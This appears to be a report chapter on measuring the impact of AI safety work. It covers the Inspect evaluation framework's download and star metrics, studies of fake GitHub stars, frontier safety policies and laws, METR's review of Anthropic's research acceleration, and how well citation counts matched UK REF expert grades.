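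Inspect can also test AI agents. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists built-in tools that let a model run commands, edit files and browse the web. Code written by the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't damage the tester's machines. Inspect also offers more than 100 ready-made evaluations, according to its PyPI page.

The figures below come from websites that track the project: Ecosyste.ms (*inspect-ai* and an earlier entry), Good First Issue and pepy.tech (*inspect-ai*). A fork is a user's own copy of the repository.

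| Date | Stars | Forks | Downloads in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 596 | 108 | not listed |
| August or September 2025 | 1,281 | 286 | 1.94 million |
| June 2026 | 2,170 | 550 | not listed |
| August or September 2026 | not listed | not listed | 3.69 million |

Ecosyste.ms also counts dependents, meaning other software that needs Inspect in order to run. In 2025 it listed none.

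### People and pipelines

Suppose a company's automated pipeline tests its code on a fresh machine and reinstalls Inspect 50 times a day. In 30 days it would log 1,500 downloads, as many as 1,500 people who each install the package once. About 2,460 such pipelines would account for all 3.69 million monthly downloads, even if nobody installed Inspect by hand.

The official logs do little to separate downloads by people from automated ones. In an experiment with 4,814 Python packages, Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, had a script download each package 100 times. The downloads appeared in the logs and passed the filter the researchers used to remove known bots and keep "human" downloads. Filtering by installer doesn't help much either, because people and servers both use pip, the standard installer, which accounted for about 93% of the pytest downloads in the Python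 Packaging User Guide's example.

Some installers report when they are running in continuous integration (CI), the automated systems that rebuild and test software whenever someone changes it. In *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a thread on the Python community's forum, one participant recalled a talk that put CI at more than 80% of all PyPI downloads. Another checked the slides and found 27%. For three well-known web packages, the monthly share ranged from 10% to 50%. These figures are probably too low, because a job that reinstalls a package on a company's own machines may not identify itself as CI.

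Mirrors, which copy the whole library for local use, inflate download counts less than their reputation suggests. On one day reported in the same thread, the official mirroring tool made 0.23% of 1.85 billion downloads. Mirrors could still noticeably inflate the count for an obscure package, because they copy new releases whether or not anyone uses them.

Inspect's own figures also suggest that many downloads are automated. pepy.tech breaks down the last quarter's downloads by version, and the shares imply a total of about 24 million. If 3.7 million of these came in the last 30 days, the 60 days before had about 20 million, or 10 million a month. A few large automated jobs starting and stopping would explain this drop better than nearly two thirds of users leaving within weeks. The latest monthly count is 90% higher than a year earlier, but a comparison made two months sooner could have shown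 a fivefold increase.

The most downloaded version that quarter was 0.3.207, with 1.5 million downloads, although the institute had released version 0.3.225 by 23 May and 0.3.259 before the quarter ended. New users of Inspect normally get the newest version, so most of the 1.5 million downloads probably came from pipelines set to install exactly 0.3.207, which is good practice for comparing results over time.

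Frequent releases also raise the download count. A computer usually keeps a copy of a package and reuses it, so a tool that rarely changes gets far fewer downloads than a frequently updated one with the same users. A participant in the forum thread gave this as a reason why Ruff, a program that checks code for errors, gets so many more downloads than flake8, a rival that is updated less often. Inspect had reached version 0.3.271 by 26 September, according to CERN's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). Its version number had risen by 46 in four months, or about one release every three days.

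### Stars without users

Automated systems rarely star projects, so Inspect's 2,170 stars probably come closer to a count of people than its downloads do. But those people may not use the software. Borges and Valente found that projects gain stars fastest just after their public release and again after new versions, when people are talking about them. Star counts correlated moderately with the number of contributors and weakly with the amount of work going into the code.

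*Towards Using Package Centrality Trend to Identify Packages in Decline* (2021) compared downloads and stars with a measure closer to use for packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. That measure, centrality, is roughly how much other software relies on a package, directly or through other packages. The trend in dependents followed centrality most closely. The trend in downloads had a strong positive correlation with centrality for 22% of packages. For stars, the correlation was positive for about half the packages and negative for the other half, so a rise in stars was little help in judging whether developers were relying on a package more or less. The star data came from packages with over 100 stars, a group that would include Inspect.

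Stars could still lead to use later, if developers choose what looks popular. Shen and Sood tested this on 622 new Python packages. They chose 100 at random and asked acquaintances to star them, and for 25 of those they also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. The packages with bought stars gained a median of 69 extra stars, and the other 75 gained a median of 19. Downloads did not differ significantly from those of the packages that weren't chosen at any of five later dates, and neither did forks, bug reports or code contributions.

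Their script tested the same idea again by making thousands of packages look more downloaded than they were. Those packages did not later gain more downloads than the rest. In the same data, past downloads did predict later ones, but apparently for reasons other than the count itself.

This differs from the music market, where visible download counts changed which songs became popular. One explanation is that a bad song wastes only three minutes of a listener's time, while a bad package can break a developer's product, so developers look at the documentation and the code. But Shen and Sood kept the number of added stars and downloads low for ethical reasons, so their experiments can rule out only large effects. In the download experiment, the true effect could have been as high as 73% of the average package's downloads. Shen and Sood also warn that AI coding agents, which now pick packages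 with little human oversight, may be more easily swayed by these numbers, and nobody has yet tested that in the field.

### Six million suspected fakes

If anyone can buy stars, a funder also needs to know how many projects buy them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searches a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars. Its detection tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns.

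The first is an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. Many real people also do this, so the tool ignores any repository with fewer than 50 such stars, which is the smallest batch that many sellers offer.

The second is a group of accounts that act together. StarScout looks for sets of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within a 30-day period. Fans of a new tool may all star it in the week of its launch, but they would rarely star nine other projects together too.

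The two patterns yielded 6.0 million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of the total. Popular repositories can receive fake stars their owners didn't ask for, because the accounts star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of its new stars. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts. The share of repositories with campaigns peaked in July 2024, when one in six of those that gained 50 or more stars that month had run one.

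Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, so the team checked the tool indirectly. The tool detected 81% of the repositories in a known malware operation that had used fake stars. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that the repositories were suspicious as a group, but the researchers set the thresholds by their own judgement, and some of the flagged projects must be innocent.

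Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. But among 580 surviving repositories that the team sorted by hand, AI was the second largest category, with 96, behind spam and phishing. Many of these accompanied academic papers or start-up products. Researchers and founders have a reason to buy stars if reviewers, employers or investors look at them. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024), an earlier version of the study, listed sellers who charged between $0.10 and $1.62 per star. Nothing in Inspect's totals suggests that anyone bought its stars, but at the lowest price, the 889 it gained between its last two readings would cost about $89.

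Bought stars don't seem to help a project much. He et al. estimated that 1% more real stars in one month was associated with 0.36% more real stars in the next, while 1% more fake stars was associated with only 0.07% more. From the third month on, earlier fake stars were associated with slightly fewer real ones. These are correlations, and careless owners may both buy stars and neglect their code. But together with the experiment on new packages, they suggest that stars attract more stars but few users.

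The earlier version covered data up to October 2024. Two more months of data raised the count from 4.5 million to 6.0 million in the published version. *Fake GitHub Stars*, a later run of StarScout by heathdutton, covers January 2025. It is one programmer's unreviewed analysis and lists the suspected projects by name. He et al. mostly avoided naming projects, since even a tool that was right 99% of the time would be wrong about roughly 180 of the repositories they flagged.

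### Dependents, and tools that people install differently

A dependent is better evidence of use than a star, because a developer has written software that stops working without the package. Ecosyste.ms listed zero dependents for Inspect, but that can't be right, because ClickHouse, a database company that publishes download statistics, lists an outside developer's package for running multi-agent evaluations in Inspect. Inspect's ready-made evaluations are in a separate package, inspect-evals, which had about 456,000 downloads a month and 687 stars in October 2026, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to inspect-ai*. A fake-star study by He and colleagues also used Ecosyste.ms for its package data. It reports that 70% of packages with fake-star campaigns had no dependents, but Ecosyste.ms may have missed some.

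A complete list would still leave out most of the use that matters for safety, because teams that test unreleased models write their evaluations in private repositories, which public databases don't cover. The best public evidence is a published evaluation that names Inspect, but finding such evaluations means reading the methods sections of reports one by one. The institute's announcement establishes one serious user, the institute itself. The project's GitHub page suggests many more. By September 2025, 192 accounts had opened an issue (a bug report or a request), and people who report bugs have usually tried the software. That is one account for every 10,000 monthly downloads. Code contributions are weaker evidence of outside use, since three accounts, two of which seem to belong to the same person, had made 1,000 of the 1,613.

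Evidence of use differs between safety tools. TransformerLens is a Python library for interpretability research. It loads an open language model and lets a researcher read the values inside it, or change them and see how the output changes. Its typical user writes papers, so a search of methods sections should find much of its use. Its download counts have the same reinstallation problem as Inspect's.

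Llama Guard is a family of classifiers from Meta that label a user's message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. Meta publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A company can download them once, copy them to a thousand servers and check millions of conversations a day, while a student whose script downloads them every night adds 30 downloads a month. The most important user may therefore add the fewest downloads, and a ranking of the three tools by downloads would partly reflect how people install them.

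### Whether using a safety tool lowers risk

Use is the second of the four steps from a piece of work to lower risk. With Llama Guard, the third step follows almost automatically, because a company that switches the classifier on changes what its chatbot says. With Inspect, someone must also act on the result. A developer might delay a release or add a safeguard after a bad score, and developers that have committed to run evaluations before release have some reason to do so. Showing that Inspect led to such a change would require a record of the software used, the finding and the decision that changed. Download and star counts don't include this information. One installation used to test a frontier model before its release could matter more than a pipeline that downloads Inspect 1,500 times a month to check that code changes haven't broken anything.

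Even with such a record, most of the credit would belong to the people who designed the test and pressed the developer to act. Evaluators would also have had other options without Inspect, because EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness and OpenAI's Evals were already public when the institute released it, and a skilled team can write its own scripts. Automatic comparisons are little help in finding real substitutes. The PyPI Stats list of alternatives to Inspect puts inspect-evals first, though it is a collection of tests to run with Inspect, and puts a program for reading data from wells fourth.

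The most likely gains are saved time and more consistent testing. Chu and colleagues' testers needed about two hours to get a published safety benchmark running. At that rate, a team that used all 100 ready-made evaluations might save about 200 hours, and 100 such teams might save 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work. The teams would also run the same version of each test, so their scores would be easier to compare. But a mistake in the shared version would affect every team, and benchmarks that measure the wrong thing would also become easier to run.

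The time saved can also go into making models more capable. Researchers who train an agent to write software need to give it many tasks, run its code in isolation and score the results, which is what Inspect does. PyPI Stats lists a companion package, inspect-swe, that supplies software engineering agents, and the documentation's first example appears to be a set of school science questions. Scores on software engineering tasks or science questions measure ability more than safety. Capability tests are a normal part of safety work because evaluators need to know what a model could do if someone misused it, but developers can use the same results to raise a model's score.

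This capability side effect is probably small, and so is the safety benefit at frontier developers, because they can build their own testing software and would have done so anyway. Inspect is harder to replace for governments, universities and small institutes that check the developers' claims from outside, and they are also less likely to use it to build stronger models. So who uses Inspect matters more than how many times machines download it. The institute could learn a good deal about this by asking the few hundred people who have opened issues what they test, what they would have used instead, and whether any result changed a decision.

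## Frontier safety policies: adoption by developers and uptake in law

The result of a safety test run with Inspect changes nothing until a developer or a government acts on it. Frontier safety policies are meant to settle that response in advance. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous abilities that its models might acquire, promises to test for them, and sets out which safeguards it will add if a test finds them. The idea became company policy in 2023 and reached lawmakers by 2025, and its adoption can be counted at each stage.

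### If a test finds this, then do that

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, introduced the concept of frontier safety policies in 2023, according to its report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy.

Its core was a set of if-then promises. One, as worded in a 2025 version, covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to any such model. These included filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not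 put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise like this, because it requires little of a company until a test comes back positive. The weakness is that a company can sign while the threshold is far away, but the promise matters most when it has become hard to keep.

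### Twenty signatures, twelve policies

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. The latest edition of *Common Elements*, from December 2025, compares the policies that twelve of them had published. METR looked for nine elements in each policy, such as thresholds, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development.

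| What the count includes | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 |
| Published a frontier safety policy | 12 |
| Policy contains capability thresholds | 9 |
| Policy contains conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Policy contains all nine elements | 6 |

The last row is a count from METR's lists. The six companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

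Eight signatories are missing from the second row. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of them, including the French company Mistral AI, as having published no safety framework. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The gap between the second and third rows matters more. Thresholds are the "if" in the if-then promise, and METR found none in the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are serious harms but mostly not catastrophes. xAI's policy has thresholds, but lists them among the things that xAI "may utilize". The count of twelve companies that have adopted the idea therefore includes at least three whose policies lack its central part.

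### From promise to statute

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, contains the same idea. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so there is always a further tier defined. Early company policies didn't guarantee this. Anthropic, for example, had left its levels above ASL-3 largely undefined.

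California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too.

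The California law makes it illegal for a developer to ignore its own framework, which no voluntary policy could do. But the developer still sets the thresholds and decides what happens when they are crossed, and it may change the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce the promises that made the company's Responsible Scaling Policy famous.

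Legislation also makes the number of adopters a less useful metric. Once every large developer must publish a framework, that number mostly reflects how many companies the law covers.

### A pledge disappears and the count stays the same

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with pushing the company to build better filters and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, but said that three things had gone wrong.

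The first was that tests gave ambiguous results. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but ambiguous evidence that a threshold had been crossed could not persuade them.

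Governments had also moved slowly, particularly the US government. The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds the argument that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists further commitments that apply only if Anthropic is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

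Whether a careful developer would reduce total risk by pausing depends on how its presence affects its rivals, and nobody has measured the size or direction of that effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that the careful developer adds 40 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of existential catastrophe) a year and each of three rivals adds 100. Pausing removes the 40. But if each rival then becomes 14 microdooms riskier, because nobody is setting a better example or publishing safety methods, the total rises by 2. If the careful developer's presence instead makes the rivals race harder, pausing also lowers their risk.

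Critics suspected a simpler motive. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* described Anthropic as saying, in part, that it was futile to be the only company committed to safety. It quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who had told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected to a later Anthropic pledge that applied only if every rival slowed down too. It argued that nobody would ever have to keep such a pledge because one rival would always refuse, an objection that also applies to the appendix.

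Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise. It also means that the count of adopters had included a revisable promise from the beginning, though many people had read it as binding.

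The count reflects none of this. Anthropic still has a policy, and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, from 1.0 to 3.4. If METR repeated its comparison today and nobody else had changed, it would still count twelve policies. The number with conditions for halting development might fall from eight to seven, but METR could also reasonably leave it at eight, since a conditional commitment to halt still sets conditions.

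### A scale of uptake

Better evidence of uptake would distinguish a company that signs from one that gives something up. The history so far suggests four levels.

| Level | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | A developer or government endorses the idea | Mistral AI, which signed at Seoul and had published no policy by December 2025 |
| Adopted | It writes the idea into its own rules | The twelve published policies, and California's law |
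| Followed at a cost | It acts on those rules when doing so loses time, money or customers | Anthropic's filters for questions about biological weapons |
| Verified by outsiders | Someone without a stake in the answer checks what it did or claimed | METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed, in part |

The third level depends on how much a safeguard burdens the developer. If a safeguard also helps sell the product, the developer might have added it anyway, but one that only slows the company down is harder to explain without the policy.

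Anthropic's filters are a modest example of a safety policy affecting what a developer does. The company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says it developed the filters to comply with its policy. It also says the burden on its operations was reasonable, so this was not a hard test of the policy. Some other companies have since built similar filters.

Anthropic took a more expensive step in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its pledge to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic therefore acted more cautiously after its written commitment became weaker.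 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented these steps as a voluntary start on the legislation he proposes, so they are better evidence of caution than of the Responsible Scaling Policy's influence.

The Tech Trenches writer pointed out that outsiders can hardly confirm the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. He accepts that there was some delay, since the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But he doubts that it cost the company much. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

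Unlike the other three levels, which concern how much the developer has done, the fourth concerns how much outsiders know. An auditor could confirm that a company ignored its policy, and a company could make large sacrifices to follow its policy without anyone checking. The levels form a ranking only for claims that a developer kept its promise, which become more credible at each level.

### What METR found and could not publish

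METR has come closest to the fourth level. In February, Anthropic published a risk report under its new policy, and METR (2026) reviewed the part on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

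One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy depends on this question. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress "dramatically" accelerates, probably because of automation. Dramatic acceleration means at least twice the normal rate. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" computing power grows 9-fold. At twice that rate, two years of growth happen in one, and the increase is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

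From mid-August to late October 2026, four METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to extracts reprinted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not. Its researchers saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next year, though they had changed their minds about bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

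If the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of the effective increase, a rate of 1.9 in Anthropic's example means a 65-fold increase in a year, short of 81-fold. The ends of the interval correspond to 27-fold and about 470-fold increases. The measurement alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which is the ambiguity the company had complained about in February.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic filed an amendment five days later, on 10 November, saying that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected of future models. It had previously told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The documentation for its newest released model, dated 9 November, stated that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall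 pace. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already written, after reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, that the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

The outside check also exposed a gap in Anthropic's public account. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A count of published risk reports would still have included the August report as a success.

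Readers must take much of this on trust, however. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that redactions had occurred, and say which findings depended on them. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Full publication could have that effect, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

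METR's independence has limits too, as Mother Jones reports. It takes no money from AI companies, but they control its access. One co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and METR says its updated rules would now require that person to withdraw. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI published richer data on its own research the same month and, on a similar measure, found only a small increase in the pace. The two companies may differ, or the measures may be less reliable than they look.

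Redaction on this scale is avoidable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report noted. The speed of research is a more closely guarded commercial secret than the behaviour of agents, which may explain the difference. On the scale above, the pilot is clearly at the fourth level, and the November report is somewhere between the third and the fourth. An outside reviewer saw the evidence, but other outsiders can't check the reviewer's work.

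### Counting citations in policy documents

Reading policies and audits one by one is slow, so evaluators have looked for a sign of government uptake that they can count. The main source is Overton, a database founded by Euan Adie, who also started Altmetric. Overton collects documents from the websites of governments, international organisations and think tanks and finds the research papers they cite, so a funder can look up how many policy documents cite a given paper.

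Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, concluded that the database has enough citation links for useful analysis in some subjects. They named health, economics, social care and the environment, but did not name AI. Coverage also depends on which websites the database searches and which languages its documents use, so a paper that influenced a ministry with poor online archives gets no citation for that influence. Think tanks count as policy sources, so a think tank can give its own working paper a policy citation by citing it in a report. This is an easy way to raise the count once someone rewards policy citations.

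The best evidence for such counts comes from the pandemic. In *Coevolution of policy and science during the pandemic*, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2021) linked COVID-19 policy documents in Overton to the scientific literature. They found that the documents drew heavily on recent, peer-reviewed papers that were also highly cited by scientists, so scientific citation counts were a fair guide to what reached policy.

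Agreement doesn't show that either group chose well, since officials may look for papers that are already famous. The study also found that most citations of science came from international organisations such as the World Health Organization. National governments mostly used science indirectly, by relying on those organisations' documents. If a health ministry follows a WHO guideline that cites 200 papers, the ministry's document may cite only the guideline, so citation counts would miss the papers' influence in that country.

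No comparable study of frontier AI policy seems to exist, and the results from COVID-19 may not carry over. Frontier safety policies grew mostly out of web pages, company documents and reports, which scientific databases cover poorly. For example, METR supports its passage on biological weapons with assessments by OpenAI, RAND, Meta and Anthropic. Statutes seldom have reference lists, so a bill could copy an idea from a paper without citing it.

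A citation database would also count a policy reference the same way whether it supports a safeguard or helps to justify dropping one. Anthropic has used RAND's report on protecting model weights for both purposes. It measures security by RAND's levels and recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of five once AI can automate research, which is deeper uptake than most citations record. But it also used RAND's judgement about the fifth level as a reason why it could not keep stricter promises alone.

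### Many parents of one policy

Even where uptake is clear, several groups claim credit for it. METR says it introduced the idea of frontier safety policies. Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, and that the principles behind such policies helped inform the laws in California and New York and the EU code. GovAI likewise describes company frameworks as a foundation for those rules. Amodei says Anthropic also influences its rivals through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds this plausible but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice to fit in. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster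 race while setting them an example.

Other causes also contributed to the spread of safety policies. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic's first policy, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test for dangerous abilities and let the results guide training and release. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, which gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a reason to write theirs regardless of what Anthropic did. Senate Bill 53, which advocacy groups sponsored, followed a broader bill that California's governor had vetoed in 2024 and a report by experts he had convened. Public attention can also push lawmakers to act.

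Counterfactual effects don't divide credit properly, because they needn't add up to 100%. Suppose a law passes only if a developer has shown that safety policies are workable and a senator has written a bill. The law would fail if either were missing, so each can truthfully claim all of the credit, and the claims add up to 200%. Now suppose the bill is certain and two developers have published policies, either of which would have been enough to show that such policies are workable. The law would still have passed if either developer had not published, so neither can claim any credit, and the claims add up to zero.

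The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids both results. It gives each contributor the average of what it would add on arrival, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could arrive. In the first case, whoever arrives second completes the pair and adds everything, while in the second case whoever arrives first does, so each contributor gets half in both cases.

The Shapley value is suited to dividing credit for a law that already exists. A funder deciding whether to pay for another policy institute needs the counterfactual, because if three institutes already give lawmakers the same advice, a fourth may add nothing, however large its fair share of the credit for past successes. Nobody can calculate either figure for Senate Bill 53, since nobody knows which contributions were necessary. The staff who drafted the bill are best placed to say. An evaluator could ask them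 which documents they used, whom they spoke to, and what the section on thresholds contained before each conversation.

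## The UK research assessment: expert judgement compared with counts

The usual alternative to counting is to ask people who know the subject. The United Kingdom does this for whole universities, on a scale no AI safety funder could afford. Every few years, in an exercise called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), panels of academics read and grade a selection of each university's research. The grades help decide how much public money the university gets. The first two rounds were in 2014 and 2021. The REF shows how well counts match the opinions of experts who have read the work, and how far those experts can be trusted.

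### Grades that are worth money

In 2014 universities submitted about 191,000 outputs, mostly journal articles, to panels in 36 fields. The panels judged each output on originality, significance and rigour, and gave it up to four stars, where one meant "nationally recognised" and four meant "world-leading". Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, estimate that in 2017–18 a four-star output brought its university about £10,000 a year and a three-star output about £2,000.

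The whole exercise cost about £246 million. Universities spent £212 million of that preparing their submissions, and panel members' time accounted for only £19 million. If citation counts gave the same results as the panels, the country could save much of this money, so people have compared the two since the first national assessment in 1986.

Until 2015, researchers could compare citations only with the results for whole departments. Then England's funding council matched the grades of 149,670 individual outputs to 15 indicators supplied by the publisher Elsevier. This seems to be the largest set of papers with both expert grades and counts.

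### Paper by paper

*The Metric Tide* (2015), published by HEFCE, the funding council at the time, reports the results of that match. The figures below are rank correlations between an output's grade and its score on each indicator.

| Indicator | All years | Published 2008 | Published 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing of the journal (SCImago rank) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Citations, adjusted for field | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
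| Citations in Google Scholar | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Citations, unadjusted | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Readers in Mendeley | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tweets | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Downloads from ScienceDirect | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Tweet and download counts were almost unrelated to the panels' grades, although download figures were missing for 72% of outputs. Over all years, the standing of the journal matched the grades better than the paper's own citations did. Either good journals select good papers, or a journal's name influences panel members, as it seems to influence the researchers who cite its papers.

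Citations matched expert judgement much less closely for recent papers. The correlation was 0.38 for papers with about five years to collect citations and 0.15 for papers from the last year before the assessment. Most AI safety papers are only a few years old, so a funder who ranks them by citations is relying on a correlation near the lower figure.

HEFCE also tested whether citations could identify four-star papers. Of the 4,930 outputs from 2008 with at least 41 citations, 51% had four stars, compared with 24% of all outputs from that year. But half of the four-star papers had fewer than 41 citations.

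The correlation between expert scores and citations varied widely by field. For 2008 papers, it was 0.68 in clinical medicine and slightly negative in philosophy. In computer science, the closest field to most AI safety research, it was 0.48. If a funder had used the citation test to choose computer science papers, 70% of its choices would have had four stars, but it would have missed two-thirds of the four-star papers.

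HEFCE concluded that no indicator could replace the panels like for like, partly because of missing records. Only 17% of outputs in classics could be matched to the indicators.

### Why whole universities agree better

Traag and Waltman dispute that these correlations are an argument against counting. The REF pays universities and doesn't publish grades for single papers, so the relevant comparison is between a university's grades in a field and its citations in that field. Errors on individual papers may average out, as in the earlier comparison of two institutes.

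An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that differences between universities account for 10% of the variation in grades and 10% of the variation in citations, and that these differences have a correlation of 0.9. The other 90% of the variation is between papers at the same university, where the correlation is only 0.25. For single papers, the overall correlation is then

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.32

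If each university submits 100 papers and we compare averages, the variation between papers shrinks from 0.9 to 0.009, while the variation between universities stays at 0.1:

(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.009 × 0.25) / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 0.85

The same data give a correlation of 0.32 for single papers and 0.85 for universities. If the differences between universities had a correlation of only 0.5, the correlation for single papers would fall slightly, to 0.28, while the one for universities would drop to 0.48. A weak correlation for single papers is therefore poor evidence that counts rank universities either well or badly.

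In a few fields, the real data look more like the favourable case. Traag and Waltman compared the share of a university's outputs that got four stars with the share that were among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation was 0.86 in physics, above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health, and around 0.7 in several other fields. An earlier analysis by Elsevier had found correlations of only about 0.3 for physics and clinical medicine. The most likely explanation is that Elsevier used everything a university published, while Traag and Waltman used only what it had chosen to submit. If so, the agreement depends on someone at each university having read the papers and picked the best ones.

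### Choosing a measure of agreement

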